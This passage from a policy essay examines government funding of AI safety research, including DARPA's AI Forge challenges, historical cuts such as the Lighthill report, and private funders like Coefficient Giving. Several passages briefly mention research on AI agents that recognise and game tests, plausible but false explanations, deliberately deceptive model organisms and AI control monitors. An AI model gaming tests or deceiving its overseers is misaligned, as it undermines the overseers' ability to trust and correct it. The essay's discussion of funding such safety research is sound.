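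NIST may also lose some of its influence over standards. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that the head of the White House's new AI task force may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organization for safety and security standards. The companies that the center evaluates would then write some of the rules the center was set up to help develop.

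### AI Forge, from instruction to program

The center's clearest attempt to set an agenda for universities is AI Forge, which it runs with DARPA and NSF. It began with one sentence in the AI Action Plan of July 2025, in which the White House told DARPA to lead a program on AI interpretability, AI control and adversarial robustness (resistance to deliberate attack), in collaboration with CAISI and NSF. Legislators and presidents often name a disease or a technology for agencies to work on, but they less often pick technical subfields. Two of the three in the plan had come largely out of the small AI safety community.

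In January 2026, DARPA held a workshop for eight leading AI companies, the chief AI officers of more than 15 military and intelligence agencies, and other officials. They agreed on a list of problems, which became 15 research challenges. DARPA published these on June 1 in *AI Forge*, a guide for university teams that it promised to update every six months. The guide also draws on conversations with the people who wrote the Action Plan. Universities are to do the research, but they don't appear in the guide's account of the workshop.

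DARPA justifies the program with a standard argument for steering. Companies have little commercial reason to work on problems that arise mainly in war or intelligence, such as keeping an AI agent from mixing files at different levels of secrecy. DARPA also hopes to make this research promising enough for companies to invest in it themselves, and to draw the wider AI community towards it.

The military framing covers a good deal of ordinary alignment research. DARPA defines AI control as techniques for building systems that "reliably execute human intent", which is almost exactly what alignment researchers say they are trying to do. One of the challenges concerns models that pursue the wrong goal because their training objective did not capture what people wanted. A researcher already working on that problem could apply without changing subject, which helps explain why *Announcing the next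 phase of AI Forge*, a post on the AI safety forum LessWrong, welcomed the program as a crucial step in getting alignment research into government and military use.

The list has already changed. By late November the site of the program's research forum, in GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, gave nine challenges for a second cycle, with a new area for assurance:

| Area | The 15 challenges of June 2026 | The nine of the second cycle |
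|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Causes of model behavior; failures over long interactions; automated explanation; AI agents; evaluating AI for scientific discovery | Predicting failures; establishing their causes |
| Control | Steerability; provenance; sandboxing; intervention during operation; predictive evaluation | Authorized bounds; steerability; autonomous research and development |
| Adversarial robustness | Compromised training data; adaptive attackers; groups of AI agents; continual learning; benchmarks | Adaptive attackers; recovery from compromise and disruption |
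| Assurance | None | Verifying scientific results; maintaining assurance over time |

Most of the old subjects could fit under the new headings, and the assurance area includes two of them, scientific discovery and predictive evaluation. But continual learning, in which a model keeps learning while in use, no longer has its own heading, so a team that spent the summer on a proposal about it would have to rewrite it for the next round. Revising the program every six months keeps it close to a fast-moving technology. It also gives researchers a reason to choose projects they can describe in several ways, which makes relabelling easier and lasting changes of subject less likely.

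### What universities had to accept

On the day it published the challenges, DARPA gave universities three weeks to describe their abilities and rank the three areas by interest. The request, *AI Forge Program* (2026), allowed one response per university, which a provost or an official of similar rank had to approve. It described projects of $750,000 to $3 million or more, lasting up to a year.

The request also required universities to agree to share the intellectual property from their projects with the other participants, preferably under an open-source license. DARPA told universities that were unwilling not to respond. The condition makes it easier for companies to adopt the results, but the universities may lose license fees. It also means that AISI, or a company in another country, could use anything released under an open license.

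DARPA received nearly 130 responses. The program's forum brings together universities, companies and government agencies to choose and manage the projects. Riverside Research, a nonprofit, administers it, and a Governing Council picks the winners. GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, a page by the company that runs the forum's website, sets out the steps:

1. A university submits one abstract of up to five pages, on one challenge.
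2. The council chooses which teams to invite to a pitch day.
3. The teams present, and the council selects the winners.
4. Riverside Research negotiates a subcontract, and the team has 12 months to do the work.
5. The team demonstrates its results to the council.

The first cycle capped budgets at $1.5 million, half the upper figure in the request. Cloud computing is provided on top of that, and each team estimates how much it needs. Project leaders must be American citizens or permanent residents and spend at least 20% of their time on the project. Students and postdoctoral researchers from other countries can take part if they get approval.

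The rule of one abstract per university means that universities do part of the selection themselves. If a computer scientist and a psychologist at the same university both have an idea, an administrator has to choose between them before any expert at DARPA reads either. At universities without an internal contest, the choice may depend on who submits first, since the forum evaluates only the first valid abstract from each institution. The invitation does reach a wide range of universities. The 129 participating institutions include MIT and Berkeley, but also many that rarely train people for AI companies, such as Kennesaw State and the University of Texas at El Paso.

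No results are available yet. GovSignals' *AI Forge Research Forum* showed that the first cycle had closed by late August, when the forum listed no active projects. In late November the forum's site described the second cycle but named no winning teams. A 12-month project starting this winter will end by about the beginning of 2028 and fund a doctoral student for about a quarter of a degree. Like the Alignment Project, the program is therefore better suited to producing tools quickly than to adding researchers to the field.

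### The Singapore list

Before AI Forge, more than 100 researchers and officials from 11 countries had met in Singapore in April 2025 to agree on priorities. In May they published the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities. The group included people from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and several government institutes, along with academics from the United States, China and elsewhere. They grouped the priorities into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after deployment.

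The Singapore Consensus offered no grants, computing or contracts, so its influence depends on whether funders and researchers take it up. That influence would be hard to separate from existing interest, because the participants mostly listed subjects that they or their colleagues were already working on. The document's more original contribution was to identify research that competitors have an interest in doing together. Rival aircraft makers exchange safety information because every crash damages the whole industry, and the participants thought that AI companies, and even rival countries, could likewise share some kinds of safety research.

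The Singapore list overlaps heavily with AI Forge's. Both include interpretability, evaluation, resistance to attack and ways to keep powerful systems under human control. They differ in who is meant to benefit. The Singapore participants also asked how to monitor AI across the economy and how society could adapt to it, while AI Forge's question is what a military operator needs to trust a system in a mission. Chinese scientists could be partners on the Singapore agenda, whereas AI Forge exists partly to keep the United States ahead of China, though its open licenses may give Chinese laboratories access to some results anyway.

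### Companies at the table

Companies have a legitimate claim to help set these agendas. They hold the most capable models, see failures that no academic has seen, and would have to adopt new safety methods, as IBM adopted silicon-germanium. In DARPA's launch announcement, *AI Forge* (2026), program manager Matthew Marge argues that the most valuable research needs both the companies' scale and the universities' depth, and that neither companies nor universities can easily pursue it alone.

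Critics base their case on what companies stand to gain. On its program page, DARPA tells companies they can win credibility in national security, use the talent of top universities on shared problems, and "help shape the verification infrastructure" for the next generation of AI. Verification lets a customer or government check whether a company's claims are true, and a company that helps design it might favor tests that its own products pass. DARPA also reserved the right to show the universities' responses to company representatives who join the forum, which could make it easier for those companies to find people to hire.

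The 15 challenges include subjects that could embarrass AI companies, such as agents that recognize a test and game it, explanations that sound right but are false, and containers for AI agents that their owners cannot trust. This suggests that companies did not bend the choice of topics, since they would probably have avoided such subjects. The overlap with the Singapore list is further evidence, but only moderate, because company researchers helped write that list too. Comparing the lists would not reveal topics that the companies kept off both. One candidate is research on whether a company's internal use of unreleased models is safe, which outsiders can hardly study without the company's consent.

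The danger is greater when companies influence the tests themselves. NIST had no stake in who won the speech contests it scored. Its AI center still has no product to sell, but it is also the industry's main point of contact in government, and a company that disliked its findings could decline to renew a voluntary agreement. AISI has a similar weakness because it too relies on companies for early access. There is no clear sign so far that either has softened a result, but this would be hard to detect because many results stay private.

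AI Forge could easily reduce suspicion about company influence. Its site lists the 129 universities and 13 government sponsors, but not the companies or the members of the Governing Council. DARPA could publish those names and the challenges each company proposed, and keep company representatives out of decisions about projects that test their own company's models.

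## Cutting, cancelling and screening research

AI Forge and most of the programs described so far add money to a field. Governments can also take money away, which may change what researchers do faster than adding it. To get a scientist to take up a new topic, a funder has to cover the switching cost and wait for results, but it can get a scientist to drop a topic just by ending the funding, which leaves the scientist to bear the switching cost.

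Withdrawing funding is also hard to reverse. Suppose a laboratory admits one doctoral student a year and each student takes five years. If a funding freeze stops admissions for two years, the laboratory will later have two years with no graduates, even if funding is fully restored. The restored funding can pay for new students, but they will lack the experience that the missing students would have had by then.

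### The Mansfield Amendment

AI researchers went through this in the 1970s. In 1969, during the Vietnam War, many Americans worried that the military had too much influence over universities. Congress adopted the Mansfield Amendment, which barred the Defense Department from funding research without a "direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation". The department told the armed services and DARPA to end any project that failed this test, but let each of them interpret the test for itself.

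GAO's *Implementation of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act* showed that the results were erratic. Of 200 physics projects, the Navy's first reviewers disqualified five and its final reviewers disqualified 47. Army headquarters overruled its field offices on 14 of 28 decisions. In all, the services disqualified 434 of about 6,600 projects. Only 220 of these were due any money in 1970, a total of $8.8 million, or about 2% of that year's research funds. Some of the disqualified projects had little to do with war, such as the Navy's research on preventing tooth decay, which had cost $256,000 over 14 years.

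DARPA, the main funder of American AI research, did not disqualify any projects. Its AI funding for Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford hardly fell either, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of government support for computing. But the DARPA office that Licklider had founded now had to justify AI research by its immediate use to the military, and researchers had to write more interim reports and show more tangible results. Some of this pressure came from the office's new director, Lawrence Roberts, who had given AI its own budget line, which exposed it to closer scrutiny.

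Congress later softened the amendment's wording and then repealed it. The pressure for applications continued, according to Telepolis' *Creating the Needed Interface*. The amendment had cut about 2% of the military's research money and apparently ended no AI project at DARPA, but it had helped to change how the agency chose its AI research.

### The Lighthill report

Britain's AI researchers lost more. By the early 1970s the Science Research Council, the main public funder of British university science, worried that AI was not delivering what its supporters had promised. Edinburgh, one of the two main centers, also wanted an expensive American computer, the DEC10, according to Chilton Computing's *Lighthill 1973 Report*. The council asked Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician with no background in AI, to assess the field. It chose an outsider to get an unbiased view, but Agar (2020),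 in *What is science for*, used archives to show that the council had steered him at the start. Lighthill spent 39 days on the assessment.

In his 1973 report, Lighthill approved of research on automation and of computer models of the brain. He thought that the work meant to connect them, mostly attempts to build intelligent robots, had achieved little. The American AI pioneer John McCarthy objected in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that most AI researchers would reject this division of the field.

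*Brain boxes* (Bushell, 2025) says that money for basic AI research in Britain dried up quickly. In *The Lighthill Report on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Bundy, who had joined Edinburgh in 1971, recalls a "drastic reduction in funding", but neither source gives a figure.

The departures are easier to trace, and Lighthill did not cause all of them. The three scientists who had led the Edinburgh department had been quarreling for years. Richard Gregory left for Bristol in 1970, before the council had commissioned the report. Christopher Longuet-Higgins left for Sussex in 1974, but he had sided with Lighthill. The university put Donald Michie, who had fought the report, in a small separate unit. He co-founded the Turing Institute in Glasgow in 1983 (Williams, 2024). Lighthill later claimed that his report had helped Edinburgh by letting it reorganize. His claim has some support, because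 the researchers who stayed produced Edinburgh Prolog, an influential version of the programming language, and began teaching undergraduates.

Howe (2007), who ran Edinburgh's AI department for most of the period, writes in *Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh University* that British academics lost confidence in AI for a decade. In 1982 Roger Needham, who had supported Lighthill's conclusions in 1973, co-wrote a review that recommended strengthening Edinburgh. The next year the government launched the Alvey Programme for information technology, and the department's academic staff grew from four to 15. Howe credits the commercial success of AI, particularly expert systems, with repairing the field's reputation. Researchers at Stanford had done much of the early work on expert systems with money from DARPA and NASA, so British AI recovered partly because the United States had continued to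 fund the field.

Lighthill also influenced American funding. The Defense Department convened a panel that raised some of the same doubts, and DARPA moved money out of robotics. This hurt SRI, a California research institute that had invested heavily in it. The money returned with the Strategic Computing Initiative. Federal spending on AI rose from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988, but the share for applied research rose from 58% to 69%. The funding of the main American centers gives some support to the title of the historian Thomas Haigh's 2023 article, "There Was No 'First AI Winter'", but Edinburgh's lost decade does not.

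### American cuts since 2025

In 2025 the NSF made 25% fewer new research awards and the NIH made 8.6% fewer grants, according to SciPinion's *The State of Science Funding in 2026* (2026), the introduction to a poll of scientists. It gives no sources for these figures. It attributes part of the fall to the agencies now paying more grants as a lump sum at the start instead of in annual installments.

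Suppose an agency has $30 million a year and makes 100 new grants annually, each paying $100,000 a year for three years. If it switches to paying each new grant as a lump sum, it still owes $20 million on older grants in the first year, and the remaining $10 million pays for only 33 new grants at $300,000 each. The number rises to about 67 in the second year and returns to 100 in the third if the budget holds, but a young scientist who needs a first grant in those first two years may not be able to wait.

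The administration also canceled grants that researchers already held. By January 2026 NSF had reportedly canceled or suspended 1,996 grants, according to *Science under Threat* (Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer, 2026). That is equal to about a quarter of the number of proposals the agency funded in 2025. The paper also identifies 53 universities that announced hiring freezes, layoffs or cuts to doctoral admissions between January and September 2025 and attributed them to federal cuts.

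Congress rejected most of the cuts proposed for 2026, but the White House then delayed releasing the approved money to several agencies. Money that arrives months late is of little help to a laboratory that has to pay its staff in the meantime.

The published totals don't show how many of the canceled grants concerned AI. Trustworthy AI research was probably affected unevenly, because agencies were screening grants for words such as "bias" and "women". A study of whether hiring software discriminates can hardly avoid such words. A study of how to find a hidden goal inside a language model needs neither, and in July 2025 the White House ordered more research of that kind. Evaluation research falls somewhere in between, because researchers in that area use "bias" to mean a kind of statistical error.

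### Economists and the list of words

In early 2025, news organizations published lists of words that agencies were reportedly using to flag documents and proposals. One unofficial compilation had 197 terms, including "diversity", "barriers" and "climate crisis". Agencies did not automatically cancel grants that used a listed word. The best evidence that such screening changes research comes from economists, most of whom had no federal grant to lose.

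Rohner and colleagues collected 28,081 economics working papers from January 2020 to June 2026. Economists often circulate papers before peer review, so the papers' dates are close to when they were written. The study classed a university as dependent if the federal government paid for a larger share of its research than at the median American university. It then compared 7,621 papers written mostly at dependent universities with 7,401 other American papers.

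Simply counting the words would not have worked, because "equity" in an economics paper often means company shares. A language model therefore judged whether each listed word in an abstract referred to gender, race or the environment. The estimate is, in simplified form:

*effect* = (*D*₁ − *D*₀) − (*L*₁ − *L*₀)

*D* is the percentage of papers from dependent universities that use a listed word in one of these senses, and *L* is the percentage for the other American papers. The subscripts 0 and 1 mean before and after the start of 2025. If both percentages started at 11, then *D* fell to 9.3 and *L* rose to 12, the effect would be −2.7 percentage points.

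The actual estimate was also −2.7 points. About 11% of all the papers used a listed word in this way, so the drop is roughly a quarter if the dependent universities started near the average. Randomly reassigning the "dependent" label among universities 100,000 times produced a difference this large in only 4.5% of trials. Papers from the less dependent American universities did not change relative to British ones, which suggests that exposure to federal money mattered.

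Only 17.7% of the American papers acknowledged federal funding, and the effect remained when Rohner and colleagues excluded those papers. It also remained when they adjusted for universities closing diversity offices or removing diversity language from their websites. They think self-censorship explains the effect better than canceled grants do, though administrators may also have pressured staff.

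It is harder to say how many economists changed subject. About half of the estimated drop came from papers whose main question concerned gender, race or the environment, but that half is not statistically distinguishable from zero on its own. Economists at dependent universities seem to have kept studying the environment but dropped the listed words. The overall result is also somewhat fragile, since the effect shrank to 1.2 points and was no longer significant when the study classified authors by their own university instead of their team's. Still, the list cost the government almost nothing and seems to have had an effect within 18 months, whereas British grants worth millions of pounds mostly changed people's topics only while the money lasted.

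Researchers may change their work even when no grants are canceled. *Still funded, no longer counted* (Xie, Zhang and Wang, 2026) recounts that in 2003 members of Congress challenged NIH grants for research on sexual behavior and HIV. The agency reviewed a list of more than 250 grants and canceled none. In a later survey by Joanna Kempner, about half of the investigators said they had removed "red flag" words from titles and abstracts, and 17% said they had dropped studies.

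### Grants that vanished from the count

Xie and colleagues mainly study what happened to NIH grants that survived the 2025 reviews. In March 2025 the agency told its officials to check awards for content about diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) before releasing money. If a project did not support DEI activities but its description contained such language, officials were to ask for a description without it. A court struck down the directives in June. In August the Supreme Court left that decision in place but put on hold the part that would have reversed the cancellations.

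Xie and colleagues found 5,461 continuing awards whose 2024 summaries contained at least one term from a list that the NIH later used for screening. By 2025, 39.7% of these summaries contained none of the terms, compared with 0.08% a year earlier. The edits depended on meaning, and phrases such as "a minority of cells" mostly survived.

Removing these words also changed the government's statistics. The NIH uses software to sort its grants into more than 300 spending categories, based on the same summaries. One category covers research on the health of racial and ethnic minorities. Xie and colleagues checked continuing projects in this category against clinical trial records and earlier articles to identify those that clearly studied such a group. The table shows whether these projects stayed in the category in 2025.

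| Project summary in 2025 | Projects | Still in the category |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 67 | 66 |
| Revised, but still named the group | 38 | 35 |
| No longer named the group | 20 | 3 |

These projects kept their funding. The software also classified the new summaries correctly. Reviewers read 70 edited summaries and judged that 63 no longer met the category's definition. In 49 of the 70, the edit had changed the stated aims as well as the name. The summaries don't show whether the research changed too, and the registered trials give only a hint. Among trials linked to projects that had dropped a group's name, 4.5% stopped early, compared with 2.5% where the summary was unchanged, but a gap that small could be chance.

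Published NIH spending in the minority health category fell by about a quarter, from $2,612 million in 2024 to $1,944 million in 2025, but this may overstate the cut to minority health research. Among the grants the study could follow, projects that lost the category after an edit account for about a fifth of the net fall. Most of the rest came from grants that were absent in 2025.

Editing did not protect awards on every subject from termination. Officials at least temporarily terminated 46.7% of the awards that named sexual and gender minorities, compared with 4.8% of all awards. Most of the terminated awards were later listed as possibly reinstated.

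This can distort measurements of how funders steer research, because much of the evidence comes from comparing the wording of grants and papers over time. If a future government asked grantees to remove "alignment" from their summaries, such a comparison could make it look as if researchers had abandoned the subject when they had only renamed it. Funders could guard against this by archiving every version of a summary with its date, which the NIH's public record does not do.

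### One government's politics

A field that depends on one government for funding is exposed to that government's politics. American computer science has long been in this position. Federal money made up roughly 70% of university research funding in computer science and electrical engineering from 1976 until at least 1999, when the National Academies published the figure. AI safety has recently both gained and lost from politics. The administration that dropped "safety" from the name of its AI institute also made interpretability and AI control a national priority, in one sentence of a White House plan. A later administration could drop that priority just as easily.

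Outside events can redirect research too. In *Shifting Research Funding Priorities under Geopolitical Pressure*, Gao and Ding (2026) analyzed 17,952 research projects recorded in Estonia between 2000 and 2019. After war began in eastern Ukraine in 2014, project descriptions shifted towards technologies with both civilian and military uses, though not towards explicit talk of war. The timing doesn't prove the war caused the shift, but a government that feels threatened may well want AI research to serve defense first.

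Funders can protect a field with multi-year awards, which can fund a project past an election, and with lump sums, which remove the annual decision on whether to continue. But neither stops a government that is willing to cancel. Stronger protection would guarantee doctoral students their pay until they finish, whatever happens to the project. That would cost little compared with training replacements.

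An arm's-length body, which ministers fund but don't run, can shield researchers from a minister's preferences but not from the body's own doubts about their work. The Science Research Council was such a body when it commissioned the Lighthill report. DARPA's response to the Mansfield Amendment suggests that officials' discretion matters more than an agency's legal form. DARPA was part of the Defense Department and still found that all its projects qualified under the amendment.

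Having funders in several countries seems to be the best protection against cuts, since governments rarely lose interest at the same time. American support for expert systems helped to revive British AI. Edinburgh Prolog, developed when British funding was scarce, strongly influenced Japan's Fifth Generation project, and fear of that project helped to persuade American politicians to pay for Strategic Computing. Other funders also reduced the effect of the stem-cell limits on American scientists. Having several funders helps less if they all respond to the same criticism, as Britain and DARPA did in the 1970s. For alignment research, Britain, Canada and the European Union could agree that each will consider good projects that another has dropped. Applicants would already have their reviews, so the second funder could decide quickly.

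### The case for letting governments redirect research

Elected governments can reply, with good reason, that the money belongs to taxpayers and that voters are entitled to change what it buys. No scientist has a right to a grant on a particular subject, and a funder that could never stop funding anything would soon have no money for new ideas. Scientists also tend to overrate their own fields. Alignment researchers are in a weak position to object in principle, because AISI and AI Forge exist only because politicians chose the subject.

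This argument supports some of the American measures much better than others. Congress is elected too, so an appeal to the voters doesn't settle who should prevail when the White House holds back money that Congress has approved. A right to choose the next call for proposals doesn't obviously include a right to cancel work halfway, which wastes what taxpayers have already spent. Editing summaries is the hardest measure to defend on democratic grounds, because it left voters with a less accurate account of the research they were paying for.

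The Mansfield Amendment was better in some of these respects, despite its faults. Congress passed it openly and with a clear purpose, although its test was vague. GAO checked how officials applied it. The government also increased NSF's budget request for 1971 so that the agency could take over good projects that military funders had dropped.

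## Public money beside company and philanthropic money

When a government stops funding a field, other funders can sometimes keep it going, and AI safety has some very rich ones. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports the foundation's commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people). The foundation committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, nearly ten times the whole fund of AISI's Alignment Project.

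### The sums for 2025 and 2026

The Alignment Project totals just over £27 million, including money from companies and philanthropists, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. AISI's own budget is much larger, counting the extra money announced in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Manifund, a platform for charitable grants, estimates in its *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) what 13 private funders gave in 2025 and will give in 2026.

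| Money | 2025 | 2026 | What the figure counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | £15 million at launch | £27 million in total | Grants over the whole program, from all its backers | Transformer; UK government |
| AISI Challenge Fund | £5 million | — | Grants for AI security | UK government |
| AISI | — | £60 million planned, £120 million added | Staff, testing and some grants | DSIT; HM Treasury |
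| AI Forge | — | About $1.5 million per project | One-year university projects | Manifund |
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million | Over $1 billion expected | Commitments, often for several years | Coefficient Giving |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million expected | Manifund's estimate | Manifund |
| All 13 private funders | About $570 million | About $1.85 billion expected | Sum of Manifund's estimates, with some overlap | Manifund |

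The rows in the table measure different things. Coefficient Giving counts a grant when it commits the money, so the $68 million it awarded Epoch AI this year counts in full, though it pays for three years of work. Some of the private funders also give to each other, and at least one of Manifund's 2026 figures is a target that the funder has since removed from its website. The real gap in yearly spending is smaller than the table suggests, but still very large.

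The biggest AI companies don't publish what they spend on safety research. Gan cites one leading company's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73% of computing spending went to something other than serving paying customers. The accounts don't separate safety research from research on more capable models, and the 5% safety share in Gan's model is an assumption.

At $2 per GPU-hour, the computing power that Epoch AI estimated OpenAI had at the end of 2025 would cost roughly $30 billion a year. If OpenAI used 1% of it for safety research, that share would be worth roughly $300 million a year, not far below the total Coefficient Giving committed in 2025.

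### From AISI to Resolution

Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, announced in spring 2026 that he was leaving to start a nonprofit, which launched in June and is now called Resolution. Two members of AISI's alignment team, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau, helped found it, and more of their colleagues followed. The other founders came from Timaeus, a nonprofit that studies how neural networks learn. In July, Coefficient Giving awarded Resolution $160 million, more than four times the Alignment Project's fund. According to Pirate Wires (2026), the award is about four times what Elon Musk gave OpenAI when it launched as a nonprofit.

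Resolution gets $108 million outright, while the other $52 million depends on how well it hires and how much computing it needs. Coefficient Giving confirmed the grant six weeks after the first conversation. AISI took nearly seven months from opening the Alignment Project to naming the winners, but it had to choose among more than 800 applications, while Coefficient Giving was considering one team that it could easily look up.

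The two groups had already worked together, and their research was complementary. AISI's team studied debate as a way of supervising AI systems. A proof might show that honest play is an equilibrium, meaning that neither debater can gain by switching to lying. But training changes a model in small steps and may never arrive at honest play. Resolution points out that a safe equilibrium is useless if practical training can't reach it, and Timaeus's theory of learning is meant to help with that question.

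This looks like a success for public money if government's role is to start work that others can expand. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving recalls thinking, when he left Google DeepMind, that most of the safety research he wanted to do belonged inside AI companies. He now calls that "a bad take" and thinks outsiders can do much more than he had realised. So the British government paid for two years in which he changed his mind and his team found its partners. It is less certain that this required public money, because Irving had a strong reputation before he joined and a foundation might have backed him in 2024 if he had asked.

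The departures also suggest that governments struggle to keep the people who steer their research. In the United States, Chris Fall resigned as head of CAISI in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, says the American and British institutes have had trouble retaining staff, according to The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. He isn't a neutral source, since his foundation now pays several of the people who left AISI.

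Irving's account gives little support to the gloomier view. He gives family reasons for moving back to California, says that friction with the rest of government has in many ways fallen, and still advises AISI. DARPA's managers also leave after a few years, but Irving took some of the Alignment Project's team with him while its 60 grants still had up to two years to run. The departures may help to explain why AISI no longer expects to hold a similar round in 2026, though it has not given a reason. AISI can still make up for the loss if it uses some of the new £120 million to hire people who can judge alignment research.

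### Company money in public programs

OpenAI's £5.6 million makes up about a fifth of the Alignment Project. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* states that the gift did not influence selection and only let AISI fund more projects it had already vetted. The timing supports this, because OpenAI announced the money in February 2026, long after AISI had written its research questions. At the average grant, £5.6 million pays for about 12 of the 60 projects. If AISI funded the best proposals first, OpenAI's gift paid for those that would otherwise have narrowly missed funding.

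Anthropic and Amazon Web Services had more opportunity to influence the fund because they were among its backers at launch. People with ties to AI companies also advise it. Transformer noted that Zico Kolter, an OpenAI board member, is on the Alignment Project's advisory board, and the UK government lists a Google DeepMind researcher there too. There is no sign that either adviser favored a project. But a rule that keeps donors out of project selection doesn't cover advisers, who may influence which questions a fund asks researchers to study.

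NSF had faced a similar problem in 2019, when it started a program on fairness in AI with Amazon. Each promised up to $10 million over three years. NSF chose the projects through its usual peer review, and Amazon took no part. The legal scholar Yochai Benkler still objected, in *Nature*, that NSF was lending Amazon the legitimacy of its process and weakening public research as a counterweight to company-funded research. Keeping Amazon out of the reviews doesn't answer that objection, because the company's name was on the program regardless of which projects won.

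Nobody seems to have studied whether Amazon's money changed what the grantees published. The best evidence on sponsors' influence comes from medicine. A 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues found that studies sponsored by drug and device makers were about a third more likely to reach favorable conclusions than other studies. These companies often help design the studies they sponsor, which donors to NSF and AISI normally can't do, so any effect on AI grants is probably smaller.

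Companies also give models and computing instead of cash, which can tie researchers to the donor's products. Britain is putting £100 million into a new AI Biosecurity Lab, and HM Treasury says OpenAI and Anthropic will add up to £200 million in credits for using their models. Manifund reports that NVIDIA, which makes most of the chips used for AI, has promised computing that the company values at $250 million over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents.

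A public funder's leaders can have ties to companies. Matt Clifford resigned as ARIA's chair in September 2026 because of a role at Anthropic. Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026) reports that a parliamentary committee chair thought questions about the conflict of interest remained.

### What companies leave undone

Public money should add most where companies have little reason to spend their own. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, a 2024 study by Delaney, Guest and Williams for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 39% were on training models with human feedback and 24% were on interpretability. One was on "model organisms", which are models that researchers train to misbehave so that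 they can study the problem. None were on AI control or the risks of AI systems interacting with each other.

Companies don't publish all their research, so Delaney and colleagues also considered how each topic would affect a company's reputation, its compliance with regulation and the usefulness of its products. Human feedback does well on all three because it makes a chatbot safer and more helpful. Model organisms do badly because a deliberately deceptive model could alarm the public, encourage regulation and expose the company to a negligence claim, since the company would have known about the danger. Delaney and colleagues expected three topics to stay neglected: model organisms, interactions between AI systems, and "safety by design", which means building AI in a way that allows stronger guarantees.

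ARIA has put public money into two of the three through Safeguarded AI and Scaling Trust. Companies have also taken more interest than the study predicted. Google DeepMind, ARIA and several charities jointly offered up to $10 million for research on groups of interacting AI systems, in a call that closed in August 2026.

AI control shows how outside money can change what companies do. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that Coefficient Giving supports, did much of the early work. When AISI began its own control research, no developer was using the methods, so its researchers had to simulate a company's defenses before they could attack them. Irving reports that OpenAI and Anthropic now both run control monitors. Delaney and colleagues predicted in 2024 that companies would adopt control if outsiders showed it was promising, and that seems to be roughly what happened. The companies might have adopted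 it without outside work once they had AI agents to monitor, but probably later.

A second IAPS study asked experts where money would help. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, had 53 researchers rate topics from a list of 105, out of 515 they invited. The raters scored each topic from 1 to 5 on two questions, whether solving it would greatly reduce severe harm (importance) and whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring measurable progress (tractability). The ranking multiplies the averages:

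*promise* = *importance* × *tractability*

Six of the ten best topics were ways of testing for dangerous abilities. The exact order means little because most of the leading topics had only three or four raters. The top one, predicting which abilities will emerge as models grow, scored 5.00 × 4.25 = 21.25. If one of the three people who rated its importance had given it a 3 instead of a 5, it would have scored 18.4 and dropped out of the top five. Monitoring AI agents, in fourth place, is a safer choice because nine people rated it.

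The second question also lowers the ranking of slow research. Eight topics were important but not tractable at that price, including securing the computers that AI runs on and finding information that is stored in a model but missing from its answers. O'Brien and colleagues think these need larger, multi-year programs. A funder that followed the ranking alone would support evaluations and very little theory.

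Theory's share of the field has fallen the most. *Whose Safety?* (2026) finds that agent foundations, the mathematical study of what goals and agency are, fell from 17.6% of AI safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025. The early share rests on few papers, and a falling share need not mean less work in a fast-growing field. But Resolution also argues that safety research at the companies has narrowed to too few approaches, nearly all of them experimental, though it has an obvious interest in saying so. Its $160 million means that alignment theory is no longer the clearest gap for a government to fill.

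The case for public money is stronger for evaluations, even though companies already pay for them. Delaney and colleagues observe that outside testers who depend on AI companies for work may write tests that are too easy, as auditors have sometimes been lenient with their clients. A government can pay for a test that no company would have commissioned. The results also need to reach other researchers, who follow the companies' work closely. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) found that safety papers from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind attract far more citations than those from leading universities.

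### Competing for the same people

Public grants can crowd out private money if donors leave once a government starts paying. Economists have long disagreed about how often this happens with company research. In a 2000 review by Paul David, Bronwyn Hall and Andrew Toole, about a third of the studies found that public money replaced some private spending. There is no sign of this in AI safety so far. Coefficient Giving's commitments roughly doubled in 2025 and will nearly triple in 2026, the same years in which Britain opened the Alignment Project and DARPA started AI Forge. The foundation attributes the increase to rapid progress in AI and an expected wave of new donors, so the public programs probably didn't cause it.

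Crowding out is more likely to happen through competition for researchers. Austan Goolsbee showed in 1998 that much of the increase in American government research spending went into higher pay for scientists and engineers, because their number was limited, and that this made research more expensive for companies too. If a field's budget rises by 50% and its salaries by 20%, it can employ only 25% more people. Coefficient Giving says there are now more promising projects than people to work on them, and it encourages grantees to raise salaries. Resolution pays well above nonprofit and academic rates. Universities and government institutes will have to pay more to hire the same researchers.

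Resolution admits it may worsen the shortage of experienced researchers. It aims to have 40 to 80 staff within two years and doesn't plan to take on people who still need a lot of supervision. Other private funders do pay for newcomers. BlueDot Impact, a training organization, offers up to $200,000 to people who leave another career for AI safety or biosecurity, and decides in 12 days on average. But a career grant doesn't replace a doctorate, and few large private grants are designed to produce new PhDs.

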